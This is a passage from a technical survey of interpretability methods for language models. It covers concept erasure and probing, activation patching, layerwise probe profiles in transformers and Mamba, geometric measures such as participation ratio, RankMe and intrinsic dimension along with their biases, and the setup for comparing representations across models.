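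If the later layers read only the first coordinate, deleting it makes the output fail even though another copy of the label remains. Their weights are fixed, so they can't switch to the other copy, but a refitted probe can. A researcher therefore has to refit the probe after the deletion to know whether the information is gone.

### Erasing a whole subspace

Iterative nullspace projection, from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this on what remains until new classifiers perform at chance. In the example, this takes two rounds. If the output then stays the same, the model doesn't need linearly readable information about the label at that layer. If accuracy falls much further than after deleting a random subspace of equal size, the model probably does use that information.

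The procedure can remove more than the label. Suppose the second coordinate also contains something else the model needs, $e$, which is unrelated to $y$, so that $h = (y, y+e)$. A least-squares probe uses only the first coordinate, which fits the label exactly. After the first deletion, the next probe uses the second coordinate, and deleting that leaves nothing, including $e$. Deleting the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead gives

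$$h' = \left(-\tfrac{e}{2},\ \tfrac{e}{2}\right)$$

which preserves $e$ and contains nothing about $y$.

That direction joins the average hidden states of the two classes, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. *LEACE* (2023) proves more generally that no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average. This is also why the probe of Sahoo and colleagues had to fall to chance once they subtracted each dataset's average. The LEACE method makes the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that equalizes the averages. It rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, finds the directions that correlate with the label, converts each state's component along those directions back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the state.

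Mean projection is a simpler method that deletes one direction per class, based on the differences between class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection removed about as much gender information from word vectors as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after erasing an equal number of random directions in parentheses. Word accuracy without any erasure is 94.1%.

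| Property erased | Iterative projection | Directions | Mean projection | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 8.7% (4.7%) | 779 | 79.5% (94.0%) | 41 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 765 | 65.4% (93.9%) | 45 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 240 | 86.9% (94.1%) | 12 |

BERT's hidden states have only 768 coordinates, so the iterative method deleted nearly everything for the first two properties. Random deletions of that size did even more damage, so we can't infer anything about syntax from the drops. With both mean projection and LEACE, the targeted deletion did more damage than the random one for all three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model as extra input. For syntactic role, this brought accuracy to 97% after mean projection but only 87% after the iterative method, which had evidently destroyed other information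 too.

All three methods remove only what linear classifiers can read. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover the label. For example, a coordinate could be $+2$ or $-2$ at random for one class and $+1$ or $-1$ for the other. Both classes average zero, but a small neural network can tell them apart by absolute value, and so could the model's next layer. Something like this may happen in BERT. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of its first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

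### Copying a hidden state from another run

Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of deleting part of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used it in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* on transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer. The models predict the next token in strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket in the basic version. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open and match its type.

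The researchers changed the type of one opening bracket, so that the model later predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then ran the changed string again, but at the closing position they inserted the hidden state from the original run. Recovery measures how far this restores the original prediction:

$$r = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}{\ell_{\text{original}} - \ell_{\text{changed}}}$$

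Here $\ell$ is the score the model gives to the originally correct token. Recovery is 0 if the inserted state makes no difference and 1 if it restores the score completely.

Patching just before the second layer's attention gave a recovery of 0, and patching just after it gave 1, so the bracket's type reaches the closing position in that attention step. The 1 was guaranteed because no later step brings in information from other positions, so only the 0 is informative. In harder versions of the task, blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random token lowered it by 1.4.

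If recovery is high, the copied state contains enough to restore the answer, but we can't tell which part of it matters because patching copies the whole vector. If recovery is low, this state alone isn't enough, perhaps because the information hasn't arrived yet or is at another position. Curth and colleagues use such patches to follow the relations in their family stories through the model.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a probe could read nesting depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, from the final layer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Deleting the probe's direction had little effect on accuracy, so they concluded that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction. The evidence for this is limited. They don't report fitting a new probe after the deletion, so depth may have survived it. They also deleted the direction after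 the attention steps had finished, when attention could already have used depth. When they removed probe-aligned directions from the vectors that attention compares, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Depth also doesn't determine which type of bracket comes next, so a model could match brackets without it.

### Parity, permutations and bracket depth

Jiang (2026), in *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, combined these interventions in several architectures. The models had to track a quantity through a sequence and report it after every token:

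- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
- Permutations: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of swaps and rotations.
- Bracket depth: how many brackets are open. For "([])" the answers are 1, 2, 1, 0.

Jiang trained transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older kinds of recurrent network (LSTMs and GRUs). Each model had four layers and a width of 128, and Jiang trained four copies of each from different random seeds. Jiang also fine-tuned the pretrained models Mamba-130M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the last two of which are transformers. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-410M only on bracket depth.

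In the small transformer, deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 32% on parity and 64% on bracket depth. Two hundred random directions with similar variance had almost no effect when deleted. The label could still be read after the probe's direction was deleted, as in the two-coordinate example. The model therefore depended on that direction but also stored the label elsewhere.

Jiang then erased the label by iterative projection at the first layer where a probe came within half a point of its best accuracy. The table gives the relative drop in accuracy, where 100% means a drop to chance. Results for random subspaces of equal size are in parentheses.

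| Model | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.5% (0.1%) | 96.8% (3.9%) | 93.2% (58.6%) |
| Mamba | 46.4% (0.0%) | 97.4% (1.0%) | 69.9% (30.7%) |
| Mamba-2 | 97.2% (0.0%) | 98.1% (2.1%) | 85.0% (35.4%) |

Random deletions did almost nothing on parity and permutations, so the comparison is clear for those tasks. On bracket depth, the erasure removed most of the layer's 128 dimensions, so random deletions were also harmful. Another comparison in the transformer's first layer, evidently with fewer directions removed, gave a drop of 87.8%, against 1.0% for a random subspace. There is therefore good evidence that the transformer uses its depth information.

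Mamba's result on parity was 46.4%, with a standard deviation of 39.6 points across the four seeds, and a pretrained transformer later showed a similar spread. Jiang doesn't interpret the result as a property of Mamba, such as relying less on linearly readable information.

Erasure was less complete in the pretrained models with a width of 768. Jiang deleted up to 256 directions, but in 12 of 16 runs the probe still performed above chance at that limit.

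| Model and task | Probe accuracy before and after | Relative drop | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, parity | 0.98 → 0.54 | 71% ± 35 | 2% |
| Mamba-130M, parity | 0.98 → 0.64 | 89% ± 19 | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, bracket depth | 0.99 → 0.42 | 92% ± 10 | 42% |
| Mamba-130M, bracket depth | 0.99 → 0.49 | 71% ± 15 | 10% |

The targeted deletions still did much more damage than the random ones, especially on parity. But the drops can't be used to rank the two architectures, because the standard deviations are large and each model retained a different amount of information about the label. Deleting a fixed number of directions also removes a smaller share of a wider model's directions, which is a problem for any comparison across widths.

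### The most readable layer and the most sensitive layer

Researchers often intervene at the layer with the highest probe accuracy. In the pretrained models, this choice could miss most of the effect. When Jiang deleted a single probe direction at every layer on the bracket task, the largest drop always came at a layer before the one with the best probe.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Drop there | Most sensitive layer | Drop there |
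|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 of 12 | 18.6% | 8 of 12 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 23 of 24 | 3.8% | 10 of 24 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 of 24 | 0.7% | 20 of 24 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

An earlier version of the paper reported no sensitive layer in the pretrained Mamba because the deletion acted on a different tensor from the one the probe read. The exact layers are still uncertain in the corrected results because the differences between seeds are large.

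In the small models, bracket depth is perfectly readable at several consecutive layers, so which one ranks as the probe's best layer can be a matter of chance. For Mamba, the best layer was the third in two seeds, where deleting a direction caused a drop of 12% to 14%, and the fourth in the other two, where it caused none. Averaging over the four seeds would make the trained models appear to differ greatly, when the difference mostly reflects which layer the researcher edited. Jiang therefore ran the erasure experiments at the first readable layer.

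In the pretrained Mamba, too, deleting a single direction can miss information that the model uses. On parity, a probe on the last layer predicts the label with 97.9% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction there lowers performance by only 0.02%. Erasing about 255 directions in one of the last two layers, however, caused the 89% drop in the table above, and patching the second-to-last layer at the position of the answer recovered 97.5% of the difference in scores. The label is therefore important there but spread over many directions.

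### Layer profiles change with the task

Plotting probe accuracy against layer gives a profile that may not be characteristic of an architecture. The following scores from the four-layer models are rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task and model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity, transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
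| Permutations, Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On parity, Mamba becomes fully readable only at the last layer, while the transformer improves more gradually. On bracket depth, the transformer is almost perfectly readable from the first layer and Mamba from the second. Jiang calls this a reversal, since the transformer's profile goes from gradual to abrupt and Mamba's from abrupt to gradual.

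The word describes the shape of the curves. The transformer is ahead in the middle layers on parity and at the first layer on bracket depth, so the ranking of the two architectures doesn't reverse. Even the difference in shape is uncertain at this size, since the transformer's score at layer 3 on parity ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across seeds. The effect of the task is much clearer, since both architectures need all four layers for parity and at most two for bracket depth.

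Testing a single task doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task. Transformers appear to build up such information gradually on parity but to have it at once on bracket depth. The effect of removing a component also depends on the task. Removing Mamba's short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on permutations and 6.8 on parity, but had no significant effect on bracket depth.

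The profile can change with the training task even when the input stays the same. Jiang trained two groups of transformers on the same strings, one to report the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to report the nesting depth. At the third layer, a probe for bracket type scored 0.96 in the first group and 0.54 in the second, with chance at 0.50. Mamba showed a similar gap.

This difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, all the scores were between 0.84 and 0.87. In an initial comparison, one Pythia run scored near chance and one Mamba run scored 0.81, but the models had learned the task to different degrees, so the gap could be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Comparisons between architectures therefore have to match how well the models perform, as well as the task.

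### What separates the tasks

Jiang included permutations to test whether input order explained the different profiles. Order matters in permutations but not in parity. If order were the reason, the profiles for permutations should have resembled those for bracket depth, but they were close to those for parity.

Jiang's alternative was that parity and permutations update a running value, while bracket depth requires a stack, a list of open brackets in which the last one opened is the first one closed. This distinction doesn't fit the task well, because the answer is only the number of open brackets, which a model can track by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. A transformer can approximate that count by averaging over the earlier tokens. The first layer's attention heads do spread their attention fairly evenly over those tokens, which may be why depth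 is readable so early. Averaging helps much less with parity, where a single additional 1 reverses the answer.

The proposed distinction also failed a direct test. Jiang fixed predictions for three new tasks before training any models on them, and none held for both the transformer and Mamba. The theory predicted that one task, arithmetic with carrying, would become readable late, but it was readable early in both architectures. A probe given only the current column of digits already scored 0.876. Jiang dropped the classification, so the grouping of parity with permutations remains unexplained.

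Linear methods can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, which limits the layer profiles as well as the erasures. A small neural network probe scored less than one point higher than the linear probe at the main layers, but about six points higher on bracket depth in Mamba's first layer. Some of the apparent delay in Mamba may therefore come from converting information it already has into a linear form.

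In two larger models without fine-tuning, bracket depth was most readable at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba-1.4B. Parity and permutations were barely readable at any layer, so these results can't establish whether the profiles change with the task at that scale.

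## Measuring the shape of one layer's representations

Geometric measures summarize how the hidden states from one layer are spread out, usually in a single number. They need no labels, so a researcher can use them to compare layers or models without deciding what to look for. Probes and interventions, by contrast, test for a property chosen in advance, such as bracket depth.

Most of these measures start from a matrix $H$ whose rows are $N$ hidden states of width $d$, with the average row subtracted so that the points are centred on zero. The covariance matrix is $H^\top H / N$, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of $H$ contain the same information on a different scale, since $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/N$. Some measures use the eigenvalues and others the singular values, which can change the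 result considerably.

### Counting linear dimensions

Suppose a cloud of representations has variances $\lambda_1 = 8$, $\lambda_2 = 1$ and $\lambda_3 = 1$ along its three principal components. Its rank is 3, but most of the variance lies along one line. The simplest measure of this concentration is the first principal component's share of the variance, $p_1 = \lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, which is 0.8 here.

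The participation ratio uses all the eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{(8+1+1)^2}{64+1+1} \approx 1.5$$

If $D$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is $D$. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a direction with a tiny variance barely changes the participation ratio but raises the rank by 1.

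Another approach treats the variance shares as probabilities and computes their entropy. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, use a family of such measures called matrix-based entropy:

$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_i p_i^\alpha, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The entropy $S_\alpha$ is computed from the Gram matrix $HH^\top$, which contains the dot products between all pairs of hidden states and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $H^\top H$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $S_\alpha$ becomes the ordinary entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, and $e^{S_1}$ can serve as a count of dimensions, about 1.9 in the example. With $\alpha = 2$, the count $e^{S_2}$ equals the participation ratio, which gives large eigenvalues more weight than $e^{S_1}$ does.

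Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied the entropy formula to singular values to assess image models:

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

RankMe also adds a tiny constant to each $q_i$ for numerical stability. In the example, the singular values are proportional to $\sqrt 8$, 1 and 1, so their shares are 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21, and RankMe is 2.6. Papers call both kinds of entropy-based count "effective rank", so readers have to check which values went into the formula.

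| Measure | Uses | Variances 8, 1, 1 | Variances 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component's share | eigenvalues | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Participation ratio | eigenvalues | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Entropy-based dimension, $e^{S_1}$ | eigenvalues | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| RankMe | singular values | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the cloud after the dominant direction is removed. The cloud now occupies fewer directions, but its participation ratio rises from 1.5 to 2 because the remaining variance is spread evenly across them. RankMe falls from 2.6 to 2. Two research teams could therefore make the same edit to the same hidden states and report opposite effects on dimension if they used different measures.

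Preprocessing also affects the results. The definitions of RankMe and matrix-based entropy don't require centring, and without it a large average vector acts as an additional dominant direction. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation can change the result even more. If the three directions in the example are coordinate axes, this makes all three variances 1 and raises the participation ratio to 3.

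Rotating the space changes none of the measures in the table, which is essential because hidden-state coordinates have no fixed meaning. Some other dimension counts do change. Parallel analysis, for example, shuffles each coordinate separately across the data and keeps the components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data produce. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, changed the coordinates of five models without changing their outputs. In a test that left the eigenvalues the same, the number of components that parallel analysis selected changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

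### Isotropy

A cloud of points is isotropic if its variance is the same in every direction. Language models' hidden states are often described as anisotropic. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as meaning that they lie in a narrow cone and have high cosine similarity even for unrelated content.

Average cosine similarity is a poor test of isotropy, however, because it depends on how far the cloud of points is from zero. A round cloud far from zero has an average cosine near 1. After centring, even points on a single line have an average cosine near 0, since half the pairs point the same way and half point in opposite directions. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) found that this matters in practice, because the coordinates of GPT-2's average vector ranged from −32 to 198.

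Their alternative, IsoScore, takes the variances along the principal directions, scales them to a fixed length, and measures how far they are from being all equal. It then rescales the result to run from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball. The algebra reduces to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}$$

so IsoScore contains the same information as the participation ratio, expressed relative to the width. The example scores 0.26 in three dimensions. A cloud with a participation ratio of 100 scores 0.097 in a model of width 1,024 and 0.024 in one of width 4,096. Whether the wider model "uses less of its space" or "uses the same number of dimensions" depends only on which of the two numbers a paper reports.

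### Intrinsic dimension

The points on a circle have equal variance along two perpendicular directions, so their participation ratio is 2. But one number, the angle, specifies each point, so the circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. A measure based on variances can't detect this.

Estimators of intrinsic dimension use distances between neighbours instead. In a $d$-dimensional space with evenly scattered points, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows like $r^d$. TwoNN, which Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, apply to last-token hidden states, needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-d}$, so

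$$d = -\frac{\log(1 - F(\mu))}{\log \mu}$$

where $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of points with a ratio of at most $\mu$. In practice, researchers fit a line to all the points' values. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 2 on a circle, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. At high dimensions the estimate therefore depends on tiny differences between distances.

The nearest-neighbour maximum-likelihood estimator uses $k$ neighbours. If $r_i$ is a point's distance to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is the inverse of the average logarithm of $r_k/r_i$:

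$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{i<k} \log (r_k / r_i)}$$

TwoNN corresponds to $k=2$. A researcher can get one number for a layer by averaging the local estimates. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) instead averages the logarithms over all points and then inverts the result. The two methods give different results when the local estimates vary. For example, estimates of 2 and 10 average to 6 by the first method and 3.3 by the second.

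### Curvature

The measures so far ignore the order of the hidden states. Curvature applies to a sequence $z_1, \dots, z_L$, such as the tokens of a prompt at one layer. With steps $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$, Skean and colleagues define it as the average angle between successive steps:

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2} \arccos \frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Points visited in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 along a line have a curvature of 0°. Visiting them in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 raises the curvature to 180° but leaves every eigenvalue unchanged.

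The natural baseline for the angle between successive steps is about 120°, not 90°. If the hidden states were independent draws from the same distribution, a step away from the centre would usually be followed by a step back. The expected dot product of successive steps would then be minus half their expected squared length, which in high dimensions gives this angle. An average of 100° therefore indicates a smoother path than independent draws would produce, even though most turns are sharper than a right angle. The same measure applies to the trajectories of written reasoning.

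### Too few points, and noise

After centring, $N$ points span at most $N-1$ dimensions. With 200 prompts, no linear measure can exceed 199, whether the model's width is 1,024 or 4,096. The participation ratio is already too low well before it reaches this limit. For points at similar distances from the centre, Chun and colleagues derive an approximation that, when a researcher records every coordinate, becomes

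$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

With 100 prompts, true values of 50 and 200 would be estimated as about 33 and 67. The order is right, but the fourfold difference has become twofold. Using the same number of prompts for every model therefore doesn't make the sizes of the differences trustworthy.

Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out every product in which a hidden state is paired with itself. They tested the correction on Llama 3, using the last tokens of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was far too low, though it rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected version stayed nearly constant as the sample grew. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses a simpler check in a study of reasoning, recomputing the measure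 on random subsets of 25 to 200 items. The trends between conditions held at every subset size, but this check can't recover the true values.

Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. Adding a variance of only 0.01 in each of 1,000 directions to the 8, 1, 1 example raises the ratio from 1.5 to 6, because the small variances add up to as much as the original total. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem for vectors that average a token's hidden states over several contexts, where the leftover variation between contexts acts as noise. It splits the contexts into two halves and computes the covariance between the halves, so that independent noise cancels on average. The amount of variation differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so a ranking of the runs by uncorrected values could have reflected noise.

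### One very long vector

In many transformers, the first token of the text develops an enormous hidden state in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, report lengths that jump by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. If $M$ is the squared length of this vector and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, then without centring

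$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

If one vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 1, the first component has a share of at least 0.9999. The participation ratio is then almost exactly 1, however varied the other 99 are. Centring doesn't help, because the long vector is still far from the others.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy in later layers then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. A very low entropy in the middle layers therefore reflects one token position and doesn't show that the model has compressed the meaning of the prompt. Recomputing the measure without the first token takes little effort and shows how much of the result depends on that token.

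### One prompt's tokens or many prompts

The rows of $H$ can be the vectors for all the tokens in one prompt, or one vector from each of many prompts. Skean and colleagues call the resulting measures prompt entropy and dataset entropy. For dataset entropy, they average each prompt's token vectors, while other studies use the last token's vector. Researchers often use the same name for all of these measures, although prompt entropy describes how the tokens within a prompt differ from each other and the others describe how prompts differ.

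The choice of which tokens to compare can reverse a finding. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of each text's token cloud for 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens, and found that shuffling the tokens raised the peak intrinsic dimension. Earlier work by Cheng and colleagues used the last tokens of many prompts and found that shuffling lowered intrinsic dimension. Both results can be right. Shuffled words share less context, so the tokens within a text have less in common. But the last token of a shuffled text has little coherent meaning to summarize, which may leave fewer ways for one text to differ from another.

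The prompt's format also affects the last token's representation. Janapati and Ji put up to 20 solved examples before each of 5,000 questions. As the number of examples increased, intrinsic dimension fluctuated or rose until there were about 5 to 10, then levelled off or fell. If two models are tested with different numbers of examples, a difference in their geometry could therefore come from the prompts rather than the models.

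### Neighbourhood scale and prompt diversity

The estimated dimension of a slightly noisy circle depends on how far apart the neighbours are. At distances smaller than the noise, the points scatter in two dimensions. At somewhat larger distances they form a line, and at the scale of the whole circle they spread over two dimensions again. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) calls this the noise–curvature dilemma, in which larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise but are no longer flat. *Less is More* (2025) found that local TwoNN estimates, computed with neighbourhoods of 128 points, were stable when small amounts of noise were added to 60,000 token vectors from a language model. This result may not hold for the many reasoning studies that have far fewer points.

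Repeated words cause a larger problem. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's last-token hidden states for texts ending in a noun and texts ending in a preposition. The preposition set had the higher intrinsic dimension when each set contained 25 different words with 400 contexts per word. Before the sets were matched this way, the noun set had the higher dimension.

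Their explanation is a matter of counting. Hidden states of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. Suppose a set of $N$ hidden states contains $n$ different last words, with $m = N/n$ contexts for each. Their estimator, GRIDE, generalizes TwoNN by comparing the distances to the $k$-th and $(k/2)$-th nearest neighbours. If $k < m$, both neighbours can belong to the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. Once $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate describes the vocabulary. This is the global regime, and the transition begins at

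$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

The original comparison of nouns and prepositions used 10,000 hidden states and $k = 128$, but its two estimates measured different things. The more than 2,600 nouns had about four contexts each, which put them in the global regime. The roughly 43 prepositions had over 200 contexts each, which put them mostly in the local regime.

Osman and colleagues tested the formula with 11 sets of 10,000 hidden states, containing between 1 and 10,000 different nouns. The transition occurred where they predicted for all six values of $k$, in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and also with the maximum-likelihood estimator. Intrinsic dimension decreased with the number of nouns in the local regime and increased with it in the global regime. Sets at the transition showed an additional peak in the late layers, which a researcher could easily mistake for a stage of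 processing.

Reasoning data are especially prone to this kind of clustering, because solutions repeat words and prompts often share a template. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* estimates intrinsic dimension with $k = 20$ from 50 mathematics problems, recording at most 30 generated tokens for each. A point's 20 nearest neighbours could all come from the same solution, or from repeats of the same word in several solutions. Counting how many neighbours share a word or a problem would show whether the estimate mainly describes these clusters.

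### How reliable intrinsic-dimension estimates are

Even with well-chosen data, the estimates are too low when the true dimension is high. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows on synthetic data that this bias grows drastically with the dimension. Tuning may not solve the problem, since *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) found that settings chosen to work well on benchmark shapes often overfit them.

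Schulte and Rügamer also argue that the estimates don't follow the true dimension, even in relative terms. They prove that a layer can't increase intrinsic dimension if it can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and almost all neural networks consist of such layers. Yet nearly every study reports an increase over the early layers.

The theorem applies to a layer's complete input and output. But for language models, Schulte and Rügamer measured only the last token, whose hidden state after each layer also depends on the states at earlier positions. If all prompts end in the same word, their last-token vectors are identical at layer 0 and spread out once attention brings in the context. So the theorem doesn't rule out an increase at that position.

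Their second argument does apply. A language model's possible inputs are separate sequences of tokens, so its hidden states are isolated points, which strictly have dimension zero at every layer. Any positive estimate must therefore describe how the points are spaced at the scale of the sample.

They also examined that spacing in three models with 10,000 text passages. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If distances of 10 and 11 become 60 and 61, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.02, and the maximum-likelihood estimate with $k=2$ rises from about 10 to 60. The estimates rose and fell across layers much as matrix-based entropy did, so Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting them as a sign of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. This is a reasonable default, and reporting both measures takes little extra work. But the two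 can differ, as they do for the circle, and a similar profile across layers doesn't prove that they measure the same property.

### What shape leaves open

Two clouds can have the same shape but contain different information. Suppose all family stories with the answer "daughter" lie on one side of the cloud in one model but are scattered at random in another. Every measure above could give the same value for both models, but a probe would succeed only on the first. Similarly, if a cloud has equal variance in 1,000 directions, deleting the one direction that encodes the answer lowers the participation ratio only from 1,000 to 999. A low-variance direction can also affect the output more than the highest-variance one, and only an intervention can show whether later layers use it.

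Shape also doesn't reliably indicate how well a model performs. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small transformers with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. They mainly studied the effective rank of the output matrix $W_U$, computed from singular values as in RankMe. Better models often had a higher effective rank, but so did some poor ones, and larger batches raised it without reliably improving performance. The effective rank of the last token's final-layer hidden states varied little across training settings and didn't explain the differences in performance. Garrido and colleagues had already warned against using RankMe to compare models trained by different methods. Comparisons between transformers and state-space models have the same problem unless the training data and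 settings match.

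## Measuring how similar two models' representations are

Unlike the measures of shape, which describe one model at a time, similarity measures show whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. They take two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. Corresponding rows must come from the same input, but the two models' widths can differ.

### Recording comparable hidden states

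The rows also have to come from comparable token positions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz chose transformers and state-space models with the same tokenizer so they could compare them token by token. With different tokenizers, a word may be one token in one model and three in another, so researchers usually compare one vector per text instead. Even then, the last token may be a question mark in one model and a formatting marker in another, because chat models wrap prompts in their own templates.

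Which layers to compare is an empirical question. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the last token's hidden state after every layer. For each pair of layers, it counted how many of a text's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none.

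In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths matched better on average than other layers, but the rule is only approximate. The first match in the example pairs a layer 31% of the way up Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) with one 48% of the way up Gemma-2-9B (42 layers). Between Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) and Mistral-7B (32 layers), the early layers correspond almost one to one, and the smaller model compresses the middle ones. Matching by relative depth would instead pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37 or 38. It is safer to compute the similarity of every pair of layers than to rely on relative depth.

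The pattern also depends on the inputs. On strings of random characters, early and late layers of different models all resembled each other because they grouped strings by their last few characters.

Finally, both recordings have to be of the same tensor, meaning the same array of numbers inside the network. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, describes two errors that produce no warning:

- The code for a Mamba block returns the block's output and the residual stream separately, and that stream doesn't yet include the output. A researcher who saves only the stream is one block behind. The relative error was 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.
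- The library code for GPT-NeoX, the design that Pythia uses, returns a list of hidden states whose last entry has already gone through the final normalization. The other entries have not.

The second error matters because normalization rescales each vector by a different factor, which changes the distances between the vectors for different inputs. Jiang avoids both errors by always capturing the residual stream immediately after a block and before any final normalization. A researcher can check a recording of the last layer by applying the final normalization and output matrix to it and comparing the result with the model's predictions.

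### Centered kernel alignment

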